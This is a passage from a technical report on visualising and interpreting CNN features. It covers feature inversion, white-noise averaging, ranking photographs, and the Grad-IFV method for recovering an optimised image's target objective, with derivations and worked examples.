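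This method assumes that the response to a sum of images equals the sum of the responses to each image. Deep layers violate this assumption, which is probably one reason the reconstructions from AlexNet's last convolutional layer are blurry, though they get rough shapes and colours right. For HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that counts edge directions in small cells of an image, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared an earlier version of the dictionaries with their own gradient search. The search had an error of 28%, compared with 66% for the dictionaries, but took 60 seconds per image instead of two or three.

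### Averaging noise

Inversion explains one image at a time. To find a filter's own pattern, one can show it random images and average them, weighting each by the filter's response. Neuroscientists have long used this method on living cells, averaging the stimuli that came just before a cell fired to get the spike-triggered average. *What causes a neuron to spike?* explains that white noise is appealing because it contains every signal, but that the method is complicated by each spike changing the chance of the next. A convolutional filter has no such memory, so it avoids this problem.

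If every pixel value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted average for a purely linear filter converges to the filter's weights, w. The filter's response to an input p is w·p, so entry j of the weighted average is the average of p_j(w·p). Products of different pixels average to 0 and p_j² averages to 1, which leaves only w_j.

If the filter has no bias and is followed by the usual rectifier, which replaces negative responses with zero, the average tends to w/2. Each noise image p is as likely as its opposite, −p. Without the rectifier, the two contribute equally to the average, because the response and the image both change sign. The rectifier sets the negative response to zero, so only one of the two images contributes. For the edge filter, the average tends to −0.5 on the left, 0 in the middle and 0.5 on the right.

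*Single neuron computation* gives the more general rule that, with Gaussian white noise, the weighted average equals the filter's gradient averaged over the noise. A rectified filter has gradient w on half the images and 0 on the rest, which gives w/2 again. A bias changes the share of images that activate the filter, which changes the length of the average but not its direction. The rule also covers deep units, so their responses to noise are enough to estimate their average gradients without a backward pass.

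How many images does this take? With n images, the part of the average along w is about |w|/2. The remaining d − 1 directions, where d is the number of pixel values, should be zero but contain chance fluctuations. The squared response averages |w|²/2, so each of these directions has a variance of |w|²/(2n), and together they have a typical length of |w|√((d − 1)/(2n)). Dividing this by |w|/2 gives the tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true filter:

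```
tan(angle) ≈ √(2(d − 1)/n)
```

| Area the unit responds to, in colour | d | 10,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 27 | 4° | 0.4° |
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 38° | 4.5° |
| 100 by 100 | 30,000 | 68° | 14° |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 80° | 29° |

When the estimate is 68° from the true filter, six sevenths of its squared length is noise. Reducing the angle to 4° for a unit with a 100 by 100 receptive field would take about 11.5 million images, even if the unit were only a rectified filter applied to pixels.

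Deep units are not that simple, and using more images doesn't fix the second problem, cancellation. The unit from the previous section responds to a bright-on-the-right edge at full weight and to the reverse edge at half weight. Its gradient is w on half the noise images and −w/2 on the other half, so the average tends to w/4. This average looks like an ordinary edge filter and doesn't show that the unit also responds to the reverse edge. If the two weights were equal, the average would be zero.

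One remedy is to measure the spread of the activating images as well as their average. This is the idea behind spike-triggered covariance. For the unit with equal weights, the response-weighted variance is 2 along w and 1 in every other direction, so w stands out again. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) reports applying the method to a network modelled on the visual cortex, using 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels. Each of the four units shown had several patterns that excited it and others that suppressed it. But the method has to estimate the variance of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair, which makes about 45,000 estimates for a 10 by 10 colour frame and 450 million for a 100 by 100 one.

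### What noise found in trained networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the averaging to two small convolutional networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They fed in a million noise patterns and report that the resulting filters are "exactly the same" as the learned weights. This can be literally true only in the first layer, because later weights apply to activations instead of pixels. In the first layer, the calculation predicts this result, since an error of 0.4° is too small to see in a picture.

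The CIFAR-10 result comes from a modified network. Some rectified filters were dead, so Borji and Lin replaced the rectifier with tanh, a smooth function that lets negative values through. A filter that outputs zero for every noise image has no weighted average to look at, so the method would miss it in an unmodified network. Borji and Lin also show averages for deeper layers, which contain oriented edges and similar structure, but they have no known answer to compare these with.

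They also averaged noise by the class the network assigned to it. For a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, although the network classified most of the noise as 8. To test the averages, they assigned each real digit to the class whose average matched it best, which gave 25.8% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Averages from logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, did not look like digits but scored 47.6%, so the more recognisable average is evidently not always the more informative one. The linear classifier's actual weights scored 83.8% in the same test, so averaging a million noise images had recovered only part of them.

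The method nearly failed on ImageNet. The best of seven networks reached 0.18% accuracy, against a chance level of 0.1%, and two scored below chance. The best network assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin had used 32 by 32 images on networks trained at 224 by 224, which probably lowered accuracy.

I think their most convincing result comes from a test in which they knew the pattern in advance. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network then classified every patched zero as a one. The noise averages showed a strong spot where the patch had been, while the gradient of the loss, averaged over training images, showed it only faintly. The same approach located a patch in a CIFAR-10 network.

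Structured noise needs fewer samples. Borji and Lin mixed wavelets in proportions learned from the training images, which raised the digit score from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 23.7% to 21.7%. About 100 images from a briefly trained image generator were enough to produce digit-like averages. But those images already contained faint digits, so it is hard to tell how much of the average comes from the classifier.

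### Ranking photographs

Hubel and Wiesel's work suggests the most direct method, which is to keep the photographs that activate a filter most strongly. One can then crop each photograph to the area around the filter's strongest activation.

The ranking of photographs depends on how the activations in each map are aggregated. Suppose one photograph produces an activation of 1 at all nine positions of a small map, and another produces a 6 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The first photograph ranks higher by the mean (1 against 0.67), but the second ranks higher by the maximum (6 against 1). Ranking by the mean therefore favours textures that fill the frame, while ranking by the maximum favours small details.

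A ranking always has a top nine, even if no picture in the collection contains the filter's pattern. With pixels between 0 and 1, the edge filter can reach 3, but in a collection of foggy landscapes where neighbouring areas never differ by more than 0.3, the top picture would reach only 0.9. Someone looking at the nine pictures couldn't tell that a much better input exists.

Things that often occur together in photographs, like the ears and grass that VITAL has to separate, are harder to tell apart. If 80% of the ear pictures contain grass, about seven of an ear filter's top nine images will show it, and a person could easily conclude that the filter responds to grass. Cropping helps in early layers, where an AlexNet filter covers 11 by 11 pixels. By the fifth convolutional layer, the area is 163 by 163 pixels, about half of the image, so the crop can still contain a lot of grass. The area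 that actually influences the filter may be smaller, as Mahendran and Vedaldi found when they inverted small windows of activations.

Averaging photographs instead of noise leads to the same confusion. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the filter's weights are (1, 0). The response-weighted average tends to (1, 0.9), so the second pixel looks almost as important as the first, though the filter ignores it. Borji and Lin give the standard correction, which multiplies the average by the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix and is equivalent to a linear regression of the response on the pixels. It recovers (1, 0) here, but it can't do the same for a deep unit, because that unit's response to photographs isn't linear in the pixels.

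A better check is to change the photograph. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and measured how the activations changed at each position. If covering the grass doesn't change the ear filter's activation, the filter isn't responding to the grass. The square's own edges can activate other filters, so later researchers filled it with random pixels.

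Another option is to average the top patches, which Vondrick and colleagues did as a baseline for inverting HOG. They trained a linear detector on the recorded response, ran it over a large database and averaged the highest-scoring patches. Of the four methods they compared, averaging matched the original pixels best, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.64 for paired dictionaries. But people could name the object in only 28% of the averages, compared with 38% of the dictionary images, because averaging blurs whatever the patches don't share.

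### What each method needs

| Method | Gradient through the network? | What the network has to process | What else shapes the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature inversion | yes | one photograph, then hundreds of trial images | the smoothness prior |
| Trained inverse network or paired dictionaries | no | a large set of photographs, once | those photographs |
| Noise averaging | no | thousands to millions of noise images | nothing, if the noise is white |
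| Ranking photographs | no | the collection, once | the collection |

Someone with full access to a network can use any of these methods, and computation time then matters more. According to Dosovitskiy and Brox, their inverse network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, but each layer needs its own inverse network. Noise takes little time per image, at about two minutes for a million 32 by 32 images through a large ResNet.

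Someone who can only submit images and read the results can't use feature inversion, but can still average noise images or cover parts of a photograph. Borji and Lin's class averages need only the predicted label. Someone who has only an old log of photographs and activations can't run even those experiments. They can still use ranking and the learned inverses, but they can't, for example, remove the grass from a photograph and check whether the filter's activation changes.

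## Recovering the objective from the gradient

Grad-IFV estimates the target objective x, the mixture of filters that an image was optimised to activate. It needs more access than any of the methods in the previous section: the whole network, the exact score that the search maximised, and an image on which the search has finished.

No small change to a finished image should raise the score, so the gradient of the score should be zero there. That gradient depends on the image, the network and x. Anyone who has the image and the network can therefore look for the value of x that makes the gradient zero.

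### The gradient of the score

The score is S(y) = (x·y)(x·y/|y|)^k, where y is the feature response and k sets how much its direction counts. It is easier to differentiate once length and direction are separate. Let ȳ be the response scaled to length 1, and let q = x·ȳ, the cosine of the angle between the response and the target. Then x·y = |y|q, so

```
S = |y| q^(k+1)
```

We need two gradients with respect to y. The gradient of |y| is ȳ, because a vector lengthens fastest along its own direction. The gradient of q is (x − qȳ)/|y|. Its numerator is the part of x at right angles to y, since only a sideways push can turn a vector. The division by |y| is there because the same push turns a long vector less than a short one. The product rule then gives

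```
∇S = q^(k+1) ȳ + (k+1) q^k (x − qȳ)
   = (k+1) q^k (x − k/(k+1) qȳ)
   = (k+1) q^k Z x,     where  Z = I − k/(k+1) ȳȳᵀ
```

I is the identity matrix, and ȳȳᵀ projects a vector onto the direction of y. So Z keeps the part of x at right angles to the response and divides the part along the response by k + 1. It does this because S is more sensitive to the response's direction than to its length. With k = 2, a 1% rise in the length of the response raises S by 1%, but a 1% rise in the cosine raises it by about 3%.

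The search changes the image, not the response directly, so the chain rule adds one more factor, the Jacobian Dy, here with one column for each variable that the search can change:

```
gradient of S = (k+1) q^k xᵀ Z Dy
```

Here xᵀ is x written as a row, and multiplying it by a matrix gives the sum of the matrix's rows, each weighted by the corresponding entry of x.

### Dropping the scalar factor

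The factor (k+1)q^k is a scalar, and for k > 0 it is zero whenever x is orthogonal to the response. A solver that searches for any x with zero gradient could therefore return any objective orthogonal to the response, regardless of the Jacobian. With 512 filters, these false solutions form a 511-dimensional space.

None of these responses is plausible, because the image would score zero under any of them. Reinbold and Westermann point out that such a response is a minimum of S when k is odd and a saddle point when k is even, and a search for a maximum shouldn't stop at either. They therefore drop the factor and require only that xᵀ Z Dy is zero. At k = 0 the factor equals 1, so dropping it changes nothing.

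Dropping the factor also makes the problem linear. The cosine q contains x, so at k = 2 the full gradient contains products of three entries of x. Dividing out the factor leaves xᵀM, where M = Z Dy. Both Z and Dy depend only on the image, the network and k, so M is a fixed table of numbers. The task is now to find a mixture of the rows of M that cancels out, as in the earlier example with rows (10, −9) and (−9, 10).

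### Why the answer is a singular vector

The weighted sum of any rows is zero if every weight in x is zero, so x needs a fixed length. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) describes the same problem in a method by Iyengar and Kang, which infers how someone weighed several goals from the decision they made. The method looks for weights that make the gradients of the goals, plus terms for any constraints, add up to zero. If the decision was not optimal under any weighting, the only solution is to give every goal a weight of zero.

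Grad-IFV rules that out by requiring x to have length 1. The drawback is that it always returns an answer, even for an ordinary photograph that nobody optimised.

Real searches stop slightly short, so the rows rarely cancel exactly. Grad-IFV instead finds the x of length 1 that makes xᵀM as short as possible. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the left-singular vectors of M, with singular values σ₁ ≤ σ₂ ≤ … Any x is a sum of these vectors with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, and then

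```
|xᵀM|² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …     with  c₁² + c₂² + … = 1
```

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It is smallest when all the weight is on σ₁, so the answer is u₁, the left-singular vector with the smallest singular value. If two singular values tie for smallest, any mixture of their vectors does equally well and the image doesn't determine x.

The calculation doesn't determine the sign of x. For even k, we can choose the sign that gives a positive cosine with the response, since the opposite sign would give the image a negative score. For odd k, x and −x give every image the same score, so no method could use the image to distinguish them.

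Other fields use the same reasoning. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) covers methods for inferring the goal behind observed decisions. One of them, from Keshavarz and others, picks the goal under which the decisions come closest to meeting the conditions for an optimum, including a zero gradient. *Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes gradient inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an expert is rewarded for. This method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and chooses the weights that bring the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the expert's policy parameters closest to zero. The reward weights correspond to x and the policy parameters to the image.

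The methods in the survey mostly assume that the decision-maker faced a convex problem, which has no inferior local optima, so not all of their guarantees carry over to Grad-IFV. A deep network has many such optima, so Grad-IFV can at best find an objective for which the image looks like a local optimum. A zero gradient with respect to the image doesn't establish even that, since it also occurs at minima and saddle points.

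### Two filters by hand

Suppose an image has two variables, A and B, and two filters respond to it. A small increase in A raises filter 1's response by four times as much and lowers filter 2's response by three times as much. Changing B affects neither filter. The filters' responses to the image are y = (2, 1).

```
Dy =   4   0
      −3   0
```

With k = 0, Z is the identity, so M is the Jacobian. The rows cancel when 4x₁ = 3x₂, which gives x = (0.6, 0.8) when x has length 1. This x is 26.6° from the response and puts more weight on filter 2, even though filter 1 responds twice as strongly.

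With k = 2, the scaled response is ȳ = (0.89, 0.45), and

```
Z =   0.47  −0.27          M = Z Dy =   2.67   0
     −0.27   0.87                      −3.67   0
```

The rows now cancel when 2.67x₁ = 3.67x₂, which gives x = (0.81, 0.59), only 9.5° from the response. The two cases use the same image and network, and differ only in which score we assume the search maximised.

In this example, the scalar factor would make the full gradient exactly zero at k = 2 for the objective (−0.45, 0.89), because that objective is at right angles to the response. Without the factor, the objective's row has length 4.5 and the method rejects it.

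We can check the answers by moving the image and recomputing the score, assuming the responses stay linear over the range. Raising A by 0.1 changes the response to (2.4, 0.7), and lowering A by 0.1 changes it to (1.6, 1.3).

| Response | Score for (0.6, 0.8), k = 0 | Score for (0.81, 0.59), k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.3) | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| (2.4, 0.7) | 2.00 | 2.08 |

At k = 0 the score is flat, so a search could have stopped anywhere along the line. All three images have the same Jacobian, and at k = 0 Grad-IFV would return (0.6, 0.8) for each of them without using the response. At k = 2 the score peaks at the image, and each image has its own answer because Z depends on the response.

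### How much the cosine term gives away

Raising k further moves the answer closer to the response:

| k | Recovered objective | Angle from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 26.6° |
| 1 | (0.76, 0.65) | 14.0° |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.59) | 9.5° |
| 4 | (0.85, 0.53) | 5.7° |
| 10 | (0.87, 0.49) | 2.6° |
| 100 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.3° |

When the rows cancel exactly, the inverse of Z is I + kȳȳᵀ, which stretches a vector by a factor of k + 1 along the response and leaves its perpendicular components unchanged. The answer for any k is therefore the k = 0 answer after this stretch. The stretch divides the tangent of the angle between the answer and the response by k + 1. Here the tangent is 0.5 at k = 0, so it is 0.17 at k = 2.

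In the limit of large k, Z completely removes the direction of the response. The response then cancels whatever the Jacobian contains, and the method returns ȳ, which a single forward pass would also give. Reinbold and Westermann consider this consistent with the purpose of the cosine term.

In the GoogLeNet experiment with k = 2, the Jacobian contributed a great deal to Grad-IFV's success. This counts against the possibility that the method succeeds mainly through the cosine term, because the search has already encoded the target in the response. If that were so, the response itself would be a good estimate, but it was about 45° from the target, while the recovered objectives were much closer. At an exact optimum with k = 2, a response 45° from the target is about 72° from the mixture that cancels the unmodified Jacobian (the tangent is 3 instead of 1), so the response alone is a very poor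 guide to that mixture.

But the cosine term helps in a second way. Suppose the response is (3, 0), and the two filters have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). At k = 0, the method returns filter 2 because its row is shorter, even though filter 2 doesn't respond to the image at all. At k = 2, Z divides the first row by 3, which shortens it to 0.67, so the method returns filter 1. Reinbold and Westermann explain that with the cosine term in the score, one can ignore objectives perpendicular to the response, and that Z makes directions near the response more likely to be chosen.

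That preference is justified when the search really used k = 2, but it can still bias the estimate. The leftover gradient is divided by 3 for an objective along the response but isn't reduced for a perpendicular one. If the search stopped early and left some gradient for every objective, the estimate will tend to drift towards the response. A fair test therefore has to compare the method's error with that of the response, as the GoogLeNet experiment did.

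Without the cosine term, each extra filter also gives the method more ways to fail. Every mixture of the old filters is still available after adding a new one, so the shortest achievable row cannot get longer. With hundreds of filters, many mixtures may nearly cancel by accident, and the k = 0 problem does not favour those that resemble the response.

### Steps and cost

For one image, the whole procedure is:

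1. Run the image through the network once and record the feature response y.
2. Run one backward pass per filter to get the rows of the Jacobian Dy.
3. Compute M = Z Dy from the response and the known value of k.
4. Multiply M by its own transpose, which gives a square table with one row and one column per filter.
5. Find the eigenvectors of that table and return the one with the smallest eigenvalue.

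Step 2 needs 512 backward passes because each pass computes the gradient of one number with respect to every image variable, and the GoogLeNet layer has 512 responses. Checking a single candidate objective takes only one pass, since one can combine the responses into a single number and then differentiate it.

The shortcut in step 4 works because the eigenvectors of MMᵀ are the left-singular vectors of M, and its eigenvalues are the squares of M's singular values. For GoogLeNet, this replaces a 512 by 150,528 matrix with a 512 by 512 one. Computing MMᵀ takes about 39 billion multiply-and-add operations. This is usually more computation than the decomposition takes, because the number of operations grows with the number of image variables times the square of the number of filters. Squaring also loses precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values more than about 3,000 times smaller than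 the largest become hard to distinguish from zero and from each other.

Reinbold and Westermann measured how much computation each image required on a server with an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Besides GoogLeNet, they used a DenseNet trained to classify the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and SRNet, which increases the resolution of rendered images of surfaces.

| Network and units | Image variables | Making the input | Jacobian | Solving for x |
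|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 512 filters | 150,528 | 17.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |
| DenseNet, 342 filters | 3,072 | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| DenseNet, 10 output units | 3,072 | 2.1 s | under 0.05 s | under 0.05 s |
| SRNet, 64 filters | 65,536 | 10.7 s | 0.4 s | under 0.05 s |

Recovering the objective of a GoogLeNet image takes about 0.9 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds to make the image. Optimising a new image for each of the 512 single filters and checking which one matches would take about two and a half hours and would not cover mixtures. It could also miss the right filter because of differences between random starts.

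### What the method assumes

**The responses must have a gradient.** Activation maximisation has the same requirement, but Grad-IFV needs a separate gradient for every filter in the layer. The input must also vary continuously. SRNet takes a mask that marks each pixel as surface (1) or background (−1). Restricting the search to those two values would have required a different kind of optimisation, so Reinbold and Westermann either fixed the mask at 1 or let it take any value between −1 and 1.

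Rectifiers cause a subtler problem because they put kinks in the response. For example, two rectified units can compute the filter response 1 − max(0, A − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − A), which peaks at A = 0.5 but has a slope of 1 below the peak and −1 above it. A search ends up just beside the peak, where the gradient is as large as anywhere else. Networks made only of convolutions, rectifiers and max pooling are linear in the pixels between such kinks, so peaks of this shape may be common in them. The method works as long as the true objective leaves a shorter row than its rivals, so a few kinks need not make it fail.

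**The method requires knowing the form of the score.** In the two-filter example, assuming k = 0 for an image made with k = 2 gives an error of 17°. For a response 45° from its target, the same mistake gives an error of about 27°, even if the search reached an exact optimum. The method also needs the right layer and aggregation, because both determine the Jacobian.

The choice of image variables matters less. If two descriptions of an image are related by an invertible change of variables, such as an unscaled Fourier transform, the rows cancel exactly in one whenever they cancel exactly in the other. The choice affects only the gradient that remains when a search stops before it finishes.

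Most tricks that make optimised images recognisable change the score. A search that subtracts a roughness penalty from S stops where the gradients of S and the penalty are equal, so the gradient of S alone is not zero. One could add the penalty's gradient to the equation, but then the factor (k+1)q^k can't be dropped, because it scales only one of the terms. The equation would still be linear in x for k = 0, but not for k = 2. Random shifts raise a similar problem, since the search then maximises an average over many positions instead of the score at one. Reinbold and Westermann leave both image priors and robustness to such transformations to future work, so their method covers only the plainest kind of feature visualisation. It can't be applied as it stands to an image from VITAL, because that search matches activation statistics and there is no x to recover.

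The image must be close to an optimum, so Reinbold and Westermann ran the GoogLeNet search for more than three times the 1,100 steps they used for the other two networks.

### Why a small gradient can mislead

Grad-IFV ranks objectives by the length of their gradients, treating a shorter gradient as a sign of a closer optimum. But near a peak in the response, the gradient's length is roughly the distance to the peak times the peak's curvature, so the gradient can be as short far from a broad peak as it is close to a sharp one.

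This can make the method choose the wrong filter. Suppose two filters respond to different variables, and the search used k = 0:

```
filter 1:  5 − 50 (A − 0.5)²       sharp peak at A = 0.5
filter 2:  5 − 0.5 (B − 0.9)²      broad peak at B = 0.9
```

The target is filter 1. The search starts with B at 0.6 and leaves it there, because B has no effect on filter 1, and it stops at A = 0.51. At that point the gradient of filter 1 is (−1, 0) and that of filter 2 is (0, 0.3), so the method returns filter 2, even though the image is 0.01 from the best input for filter 1 and 0.3 from the best input for filter 2. The method would have returned filter 1 only if the search had brought A within 0.003 of its best value, 0.5. As A approaches 0.5, the estimate stays 90° off until A is that close, then abruptly becomes correct.

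The squashing function can also make the gradient a misleading measure of distance, because it multiplies the gradient for a pixel of brightness p by p(1 − p). The multiplier is useful at the edge of the brightness range. The three-by-three edge filter from the start of the report responds most strongly when the right column is completely white, and the slope with respect to those pixels is always 1. At p = 0.999 the multiplier is about 0.001, so the gradient nearly vanishes where the search ends, as the method requires.

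The multiplier is just as small for a pixel close to the wrong extreme. A pixel in the left column should be black, but if it is stuck at 0.999, its gradient is about 250 times smaller than it would be at mid-grey, so it looks almost finished even though its value is nearly as wrong as possible. The multiplier applies to every filter's row, so pixels close to black or white contribute little evidence about x, whether or not their values are right, and the estimate depends mainly on the pixels in between.

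Reinbold and Westermann acknowledge that the size of a gradient doesn't in general show how far an input is from an optimal one. This is their main reason for doubting that the method would work across two networks.

A result from inverse optimisation suggests that more data would not necessarily help. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, studied methods that infer a goal by minimising how badly the observed decisions violate the conditions for an optimum, including the method of Keshavarz and others. They proved that when the decisions contain random errors, these methods can produce the wrong goal however many decisions are used. The errors shift the decisions, whereas the methods measure the loss in the objective and the violation of constraints. The proof covers convex problems, so it doesn't apply directly to deep networks. But a similar bias could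 remain if someone stacked the matrices from many images optimised for the same objective and solved for one x.

Aswani and colleagues instead choose the goal whose predicted decisions lie closest to the observed ones. This converges to the right goal under their conditions, but they prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm is known. Their version that tries goals one by one is practical for at most four or five unknown parameters, and there are 512 here.

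Curvature and scale also explain which filters are most likely to appear as false answers. A filter that barely responds to any change in the image has a row with a small norm in every Jacobian, so it always looks close to an optimum. A dead filter, whose output never changes, has a row of zeros, and the calculation so far would let Grad-IFV return it for every image.

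## Excluding answers that fit every input

Reinbold and Westermann call answers that fit every image, such as a dead filter, trivial solutions, whatever the search maximised. Dead filters are a side effect of the rectifier. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) defines a dead unit as one whose input to the rectifier is negative for every training example, so its output and derivative are always zero. Training then stops changing the unit's weights, so it tends to stay dead. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) examines a convolutional network in which a sizeable group of units fired on no sample.

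If a filter is dead for every image, optimisation can't produce an input that activates it, because the search has no gradient to follow and stays at its random starting pixels. But a filter that is dead on photographs could still respond to some unnatural pattern, so it is safer to check for dead filters on optimised images.

### Outputs with a constant sum

Trivial solutions can also involve filters that work normally. The main example is the last layer of a classifier, where softmax turns the class outputs into probabilities. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Outputs of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials, so the extra factor of e⁵ cancels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check with ten classes and 1,000 random inputs to the last layer. Across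 100 random shifts, combined with changes of coordinates, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

Adding the same number to every class output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss doesn't depend on the sum of the outputs. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, does affect the sum. Suppose a unit in the layer below connects to three class outputs with weights 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting 2 from each weight gives 1, −1 and 0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the sum of squared weights from 14 to 2. Weight decay therefore pushes the weights towards these smaller values, which add up to zero. Once the weights from every unit in the layer below add up to zero, the sum of the class outputs is the same for every image.

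*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows how fast this happens. Without weight decay, the sum of these weights stays at its initial value, at least when the training steps are very small. With weight decay of strength λ, the sum shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, so less than 1% is left by λt = 5. The sums measured in the last layer of a VGG-16 closely followed this curve.

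Reinbold and Westermann presume that the constant sum in their DenseNet has the same cause, which is consistent with their use of weight decay in training.

### An example with three outputs

Take a network with three outputs that always add up to zero, and an image optimised for the first output alone, so the target is (1, 0, 0). Let k = 0, which makes the score a plain weighted sum of the outputs. If the search has finished, no small change to the image raises output 1, so its row in the Jacobian is zero. The other two rows must then be opposites, because all three add up to zero:

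```
             A     B
output 1     0     0
output 2     3     0
output 3    −3     0
```

The target (1, 0, 0) gives a zero row, as it should. But (1, 1, 1), which adds all three rows, also gives zero, and so does any linear combination of these two vectors, such as (0, 1, 1). Two singular values therefore tie for smallest, and the decomposition can return any direction in the plane that contains these vectors.

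If the search stops slightly early, the result is worse. Suppose output 1 still has a slope of 0.01 with respect to B, and outputs 2 and 3 each have a slope of −0.005. The row for the target has length 0.01, while the row for (1, 1, 1) is still zero, so Grad-IFV returns (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which is 54.7° from the target. A longer search wouldn't fix this, because it could at best restore the tie.

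The remedy is to allow only objectives perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), which means objectives whose weights add up to zero. The singular vectors of the unfinished example are:

| Objective | Length of its row | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0 | no |
| (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0.012 | yes |
| (0, 0.71, −0.71) | 4.24 | yes |

The method now returns the second one, (2, −1, −1)/√6. It is 35.3° from the target because the target's weights don't add up to zero, not because of an estimation error. Subtracting the target's average weight, 1/3, from each entry projects the target in the same way and gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which points in exactly the direction the method returned.

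The average weight cannot be recovered. Adding the same amount to every weight adds that amount times the sum of the outputs to the score, and here that sum is zero for every image. For example, the objective (1, 0, 0) scores an image by output 1, and (0, −1, −1) scores it by minus the sum of outputs 2 and 3, which is the same number. The two searches would proceed identically, so no method could determine from the image which objective produced it.

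More images don't help either, because the same cancellation occurs in every one. More observations can help in a related problem, inferring the goal behind a movement from part of its path. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) uses the rank of a "recovery matrix" to indicate whether the observations are rich enough to recover the goal's weights. The rank never falls as observations accumulate, so observing more of the movement can resolve an ambiguity.

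Someone who knows from another source that the target was a single output can project each of the three candidates and see that only output 1 fits. How much is lost also depends on the target. With ten outputs, subtracting the average changes the direction of a single-output target by only 18.4°, but it completely removes a target that weights all ten equally.

### The critical space

For one image, the mixtures of rows that cancel form a subspace called the co-kernel of the Jacobian. A trivial solution at k = 0 lies in the co-kernel for every image. Reinbold and Westermann define the critical space C as the set of all vectors perpendicular to these shared mixtures:

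```
C = (intersection of coker Dy over all images)^⊥
```

In the three-output example, C is the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. If output 3 were dead instead, C would be the plane of vectors whose third entry is zero.

For k above 0, the matrix Z multiplies the objective x before the Jacobian does, so Zx must lie in C. If the outputs add up to zero, the response is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), so Z doesn't change that direction and the restriction on x is the same as for k = 0. If they add up to a nonzero constant, the allowed objectives differ from image to image, even though C is the same for every image.

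The restriction barely changes the calculation. The allowed objectives form a subspace, so each can be written as x = Uσ, where the columns of the matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The method uses singular value decomposition, as before, to find the σ of length 1 that minimizes the length of σᵀUᵀZ Dy, then converts σ back to x. With ten outputs and one trivial direction, σ has nine entries.

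Because C is the same for every image, it can't exclude a filter that is inactive on one image but active on others. If a rectified filter's input is negative at every position in an image, its row for that image is zero, and the cosine term doesn't lengthen it. Such a filter would be a false answer at any k. This can't have been common in the GoogLeNet experiment, where Grad-IFV did well without any restriction. Removing filters with zero response before solving would be a simple precaution, since they add nothing to the score.

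### Estimating the critical space

For a classifier's last layer, one could look for a constant sum directly in the weights. Reinbold and Westermann wanted a method that works for any layer of any network, so they estimate C from sample images:

1. Draw random target objectives, optimise an image for each, and compute its Jacobian.
2. Decompose each Jacobian and keep the left-singular vectors whose singular values are below a threshold ρ times the largest one. These vectors span a subspace of mixtures that nearly cancel for that image.
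3. Take two of the subspaces and merge them into one that contains the directions they roughly share.
4. Repeat step 3 until one subspace is left. C consists of everything perpendicular to it.

The target objectives in step 1 need some variety. When there are many filters, a vector drawn uniformly at random almost never comes close to a single filter, which is what people usually visualise. Reinbold and Westermann therefore first draw a sparsity score between 0 (all weights equal) and 1 (a single filter), then adjust a random vector until it has that score. They had also tried to find C by numerical optimisation, but dropped that approach as unreliable. With uniform sampling, the optimisation often got stuck on a space that worked poorly for sparse targets.

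Merging relies on principal angles, which compare two subspaces one direction at a time. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) defines the first as the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. One singular value decomposition gives all the angles and the pairs of vectors that form them. The angles are unique even when the vectors aren't, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019).

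An angle of zero means that the subspaces share a direction exactly. This almost never happens with real Jacobians because of rounding errors and unfinished searches, so an exact intersection would usually be empty. The algorithm instead drops pairs of vectors more than 45° apart and replaces each remaining pair with a vector between them. If one subspace already comes from several merges, the new vector lies proportionally closer to it.

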